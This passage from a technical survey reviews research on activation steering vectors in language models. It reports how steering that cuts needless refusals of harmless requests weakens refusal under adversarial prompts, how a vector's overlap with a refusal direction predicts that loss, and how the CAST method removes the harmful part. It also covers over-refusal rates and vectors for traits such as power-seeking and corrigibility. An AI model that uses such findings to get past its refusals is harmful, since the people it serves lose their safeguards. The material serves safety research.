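In Goyal and Daumé's experiments on needless refusals, steered models usually still refused harmful requests, but only when users asked plainly. The table gives results for a difference-in-means vector. The safety score is based on how harmful a separate classifier rates the answers, and a higher score is safer.

| Model | Harmless requests answered, before and after | Safety on plain harmful requests, before and after | Safety under adversarial prompts, before and after |
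| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Safety under adversarial prompts fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of method and model. On plain harmful requests, it fell significantly in only four combinations, by 7 to 10 points. The vectors' training data included examples of the model refusing harmful requests, but leaving out those examples made little difference to the results.

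Steering Llama 3.1 8B with a difference in means raised the share of answers that followed new information in the prompt from 35% to 52%. With no extra information, the model's accuracy hardly changed (49% to 48%). But when the prompt contained a related fact that didn't answer the question, such as the winner of the same championship in a different year, accuracy fell from 46% to 25%. Steering apparently made the model rely more on information in the prompt, whether or not it was relevant.

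To explain the loss of safety, Goyal and Daumé compared activations for harmless requests, plain harmful requests and harmful requests with adversarial wording. The adversarial wording moved the activations toward those of harmless requests. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score is above 0, and a plain harmful request scores 5 while an adversarial one scores 1. If steering lowers every score by 2, the model still refuses the first request, now at 3, but answers the second, now at $-1$. A test that uses only plain requests would miss this loss of safety.

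This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is a plot of the activations along the two directions in which they vary most, which leaves out most of their information.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

Steering vectors for traits seemingly unrelated to refusal can still affect whether a model refuses harmful requests, as Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They applied Contrastive Activation Addition to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and measured the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer. Steering typically changed this share by less than 15 percentage points without adversarial prompts, but with them, some vectors raised it by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50.

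A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of how steering toward it affected safety. Steering toward openness generally weakened safety, as might be expected, but steering toward coordinating with other AI systems strengthened it.

The proposed mechanism depends on the angle between the steering vector and a refusal direction $\hat r$, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, scaled to length 1. Adding $\hat r$ makes the model refuse more, so adding a steering vector that points partly the opposite way should make it refuse less. For example, in two dimensions, if the steering vector $v$ is (2, 1) and $\hat r$ is (0, $-1$), their cosine similarity is $-0.45$, so adding $v$ also moves the activations away from the refusal direction.

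In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction strongly predicted its effect on unsafe answers, with correlations between $-0.92$ and $-0.95$. There was no clear relationship in the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B. These figures are for the kind of adversarial prompt with the clearest effect, and the reported p-value for the smallest model implies only about nine vectors per model. Still, such strong correlations in five models are unlikely to be chance.

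Li and colleagues also tried removing the overlap:

$$v^{\perp} = v - (v \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

In the example, this leaves (2, 0), which no longer pushes against refusal. Removing the overlap shrank the change in safety by an average of 15 to 25% in the models above 3 billion parameters, and by 11% in the smallest. If the overlap were the whole cause, the change should have disappeared. So although the overlap predicts the change well, it seems to account directly for only a small part of it.

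Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why removing the overlap with the measured refusal direction has a weak effect. Refusal may depend on several directions, so a vector with no overlap with one can still push against the others. Later layers could also recreate the removed part. If vectors that oppose the measured direction usually oppose the others as well, the first explanation would account for both the weak effect and the strong correlation.

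A vector's overlap with the refusal direction also affects how often the model needlessly refuses ordinary users. The self-awareness vector, which opposed the refusal direction, reduced these refusals, while a vector aligned with the refusal direction greatly increased them.

### Removing the part that weakens safety

Li and Kasneci's method, CAST (Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering), searches for whichever direction in the steering vector causes the damage, instead of removing a known refusal direction. It is unrelated to the earlier CAST, which steers only when a prompt meets a condition.

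The method starts with a finished steering vector $v$ and a random direction $\hat r$ of length 1. It removes the part of $v$ along $\hat r$, scales the result back to the original length and tests the corrected vector in three ways:

1. On harmful requests, does the model still give refusal words such as "cannot" as much probability as it would without steering?
2. On prompts about the target trait, does the output stay close to that of the original steered model?
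3. On harmless requests, does the model avoid refusing more than it would without steering?

Gradient descent then adjusts $\hat r$ to improve the first result, subject to limits on the other two. The weights on these limits adjust themselves, as in MuCoLa. The measure of refusal adds up one term for each word $w$ on a short list of refusal words:

$$\sum_{w} P_0(w)\,\big[\ln P_0(w) - \ln P_v(w)\big]$$

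Here $P_0$ and $P_v$ are the probabilities under the unsteered and steered models. Lowering the probability of "cannot" from 0.8 to 0.4 adds 0.55 to the loss, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 subtracts 0.09. Minimising the loss therefore favours making the model refuse harmful requests more often than it did originally.

The next table shows the share of unsafe answers, averaged over three traits and seven kinds of test, including three kinds of adversarial prompt that weren't used in training. The last column compares the corrected vector's effect on the target trait with the original vector's, as rated by GPT-4o.

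| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | CAST | Target effect kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 105% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 113% |

On Llama, CAST removed more than 90% of the unsafe answers that the original vector had added. On the Qwen models, it reduced unsafe answers to below the level without steering. Compared with the original vector, it raised refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests by at most about 4 points. The target effect was weakest on Qwen 2.5 14B when steering toward the traits, at around 75% of the original vector's effect.

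The paper reports that, after correction, steering added no more than 5 points of unsafe answers on any kind of test, but this holds only for averages over the three traits. For corrigibility on Llama at the highest strength, steering still added 12.5 points on one test after correction, compared with 47.2 for the original vector.

The method also worked for a vector that makes answers shorter, which has no obvious connection to refusal. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the original vector raised the share of unsafe answers by 8 points. The corrected vector lowered it to 12 points below the unsteered level and shortened answers just as much.

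Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of a vector that harms safety is largely separable from the part that produces the target behaviour. The results support this, but on the Qwen models CAST raised safety above its original level. Removing a harmful part should only have restored that level, so the remaining vector must itself make refusal more likely.

The separation also depends on the limits. In a test on Llama, the original corrigibility vector raised the trait score by 1.68 on a 10-point scale, and the corrected vector raised it by 1.75. Correcting the vector without the limit on changes to the target effect lowered the score by 1.34 relative to the unsteered model. Loosening this limit on Qwen 2.5 14B reduced unsafe answers a little further but removed more than half of the effect on power-seeking. Training each corrected vector took about 90 to 120 minutes on one high-end GPU, compared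 with a few minutes for an ordinary steering vector.

Safety tests cover only the adversarial prompts that researchers include. A model too damaged to write a useful answer can also look safe, so Li and colleagues had their judge label incomprehensible responses separately from safe ones.

### Side effects at equal target effect

Many methods aim to limit side effects by making the smallest possible change, by penalising KL divergence, or by steering only when a condition is met. These methods are easy to overrate because weaker steering usually reduces the intended effect too. A fair comparison requires adjusting each method until all have the same intended effect, then measuring their side effects.

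In theory, a KL penalty does well on this test because the KL-regularised distribution $q^*$ has the smallest possible divergence from the base model for the average reward it achieves. A distribution with the same average reward and a smaller divergence would score higher on the KL-regularised objective, but $q^*$ already maximises that objective. In practice, MISVO's penalty cut divergence by more than two-thirds and slightly raised the reward.

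KL divergence is an average, so it is a poor measure of rare cases. If steering changes the output drastically on one prompt in 1,000, with a divergence of 5, and not at all on the others, the average divergence is only 0.005. Adversarial prompts and minority dialects are rare in ordinary test data, so a small average divergence could hide the most serious side effects.

Siu and colleagues tested a filter that rejects candidate vectors if they cause too much KL divergence on ordinary instructions. Without the filter, entanglement often more than doubled, but steering against hallucination and toward answering harmful requests was at least as effective. The filter may therefore have reduced entanglement partly by selecting weaker interventions.

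Their results for conditional steering come closer to a fair comparison. When the target was willingness to answer harmful requests, conditional steering was as effective as unfiltered steering on all three models, and its entanglement was closer to the filtered level. It did poorly on bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the condition, so the steering activated too often. A condition also doesn't change what steering does where it is active. Conditional steering against hallucination still made Llama more biased and less likely to refuse harmful requests.

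In Goyal and Daumé's results for Qwen 2.5 7B, three methods each raised the share of harmless requests answered by 10 points. Safety under adversarial prompts fell by a similar amount with each method, between 14 and 18 points.

Partial orthogonalisation, also tested on Llama 3.1 8B, tries to avoid side effects by removing the part of the steering vector that overlaps with genuine refusal. It raised the answer rate on harmless requests by 9 points and lowered safety under adversarial prompts by 25 points, while a difference in means raised the answer rate by 8 and lowered safety by 28. On a second, harder set of harmless requests, partial orthogonalisation raised the answer rate by 57 points, compared with 15 for the difference in means. It therefore looks slightly or much better depending on which set of requests defines the target effect.

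CAST has the clearest advantage at a similar target effect, because it explicitly limits how far the corrected vector can depart from the original's behaviour. It reduces the safety side effect it was trained to reduce, but not necessarily other side effects. Llama 3.1 8B's score on school mathematics fell by 6.8 points with the original corrigibility vector and by 6.7 points with the corrected one.
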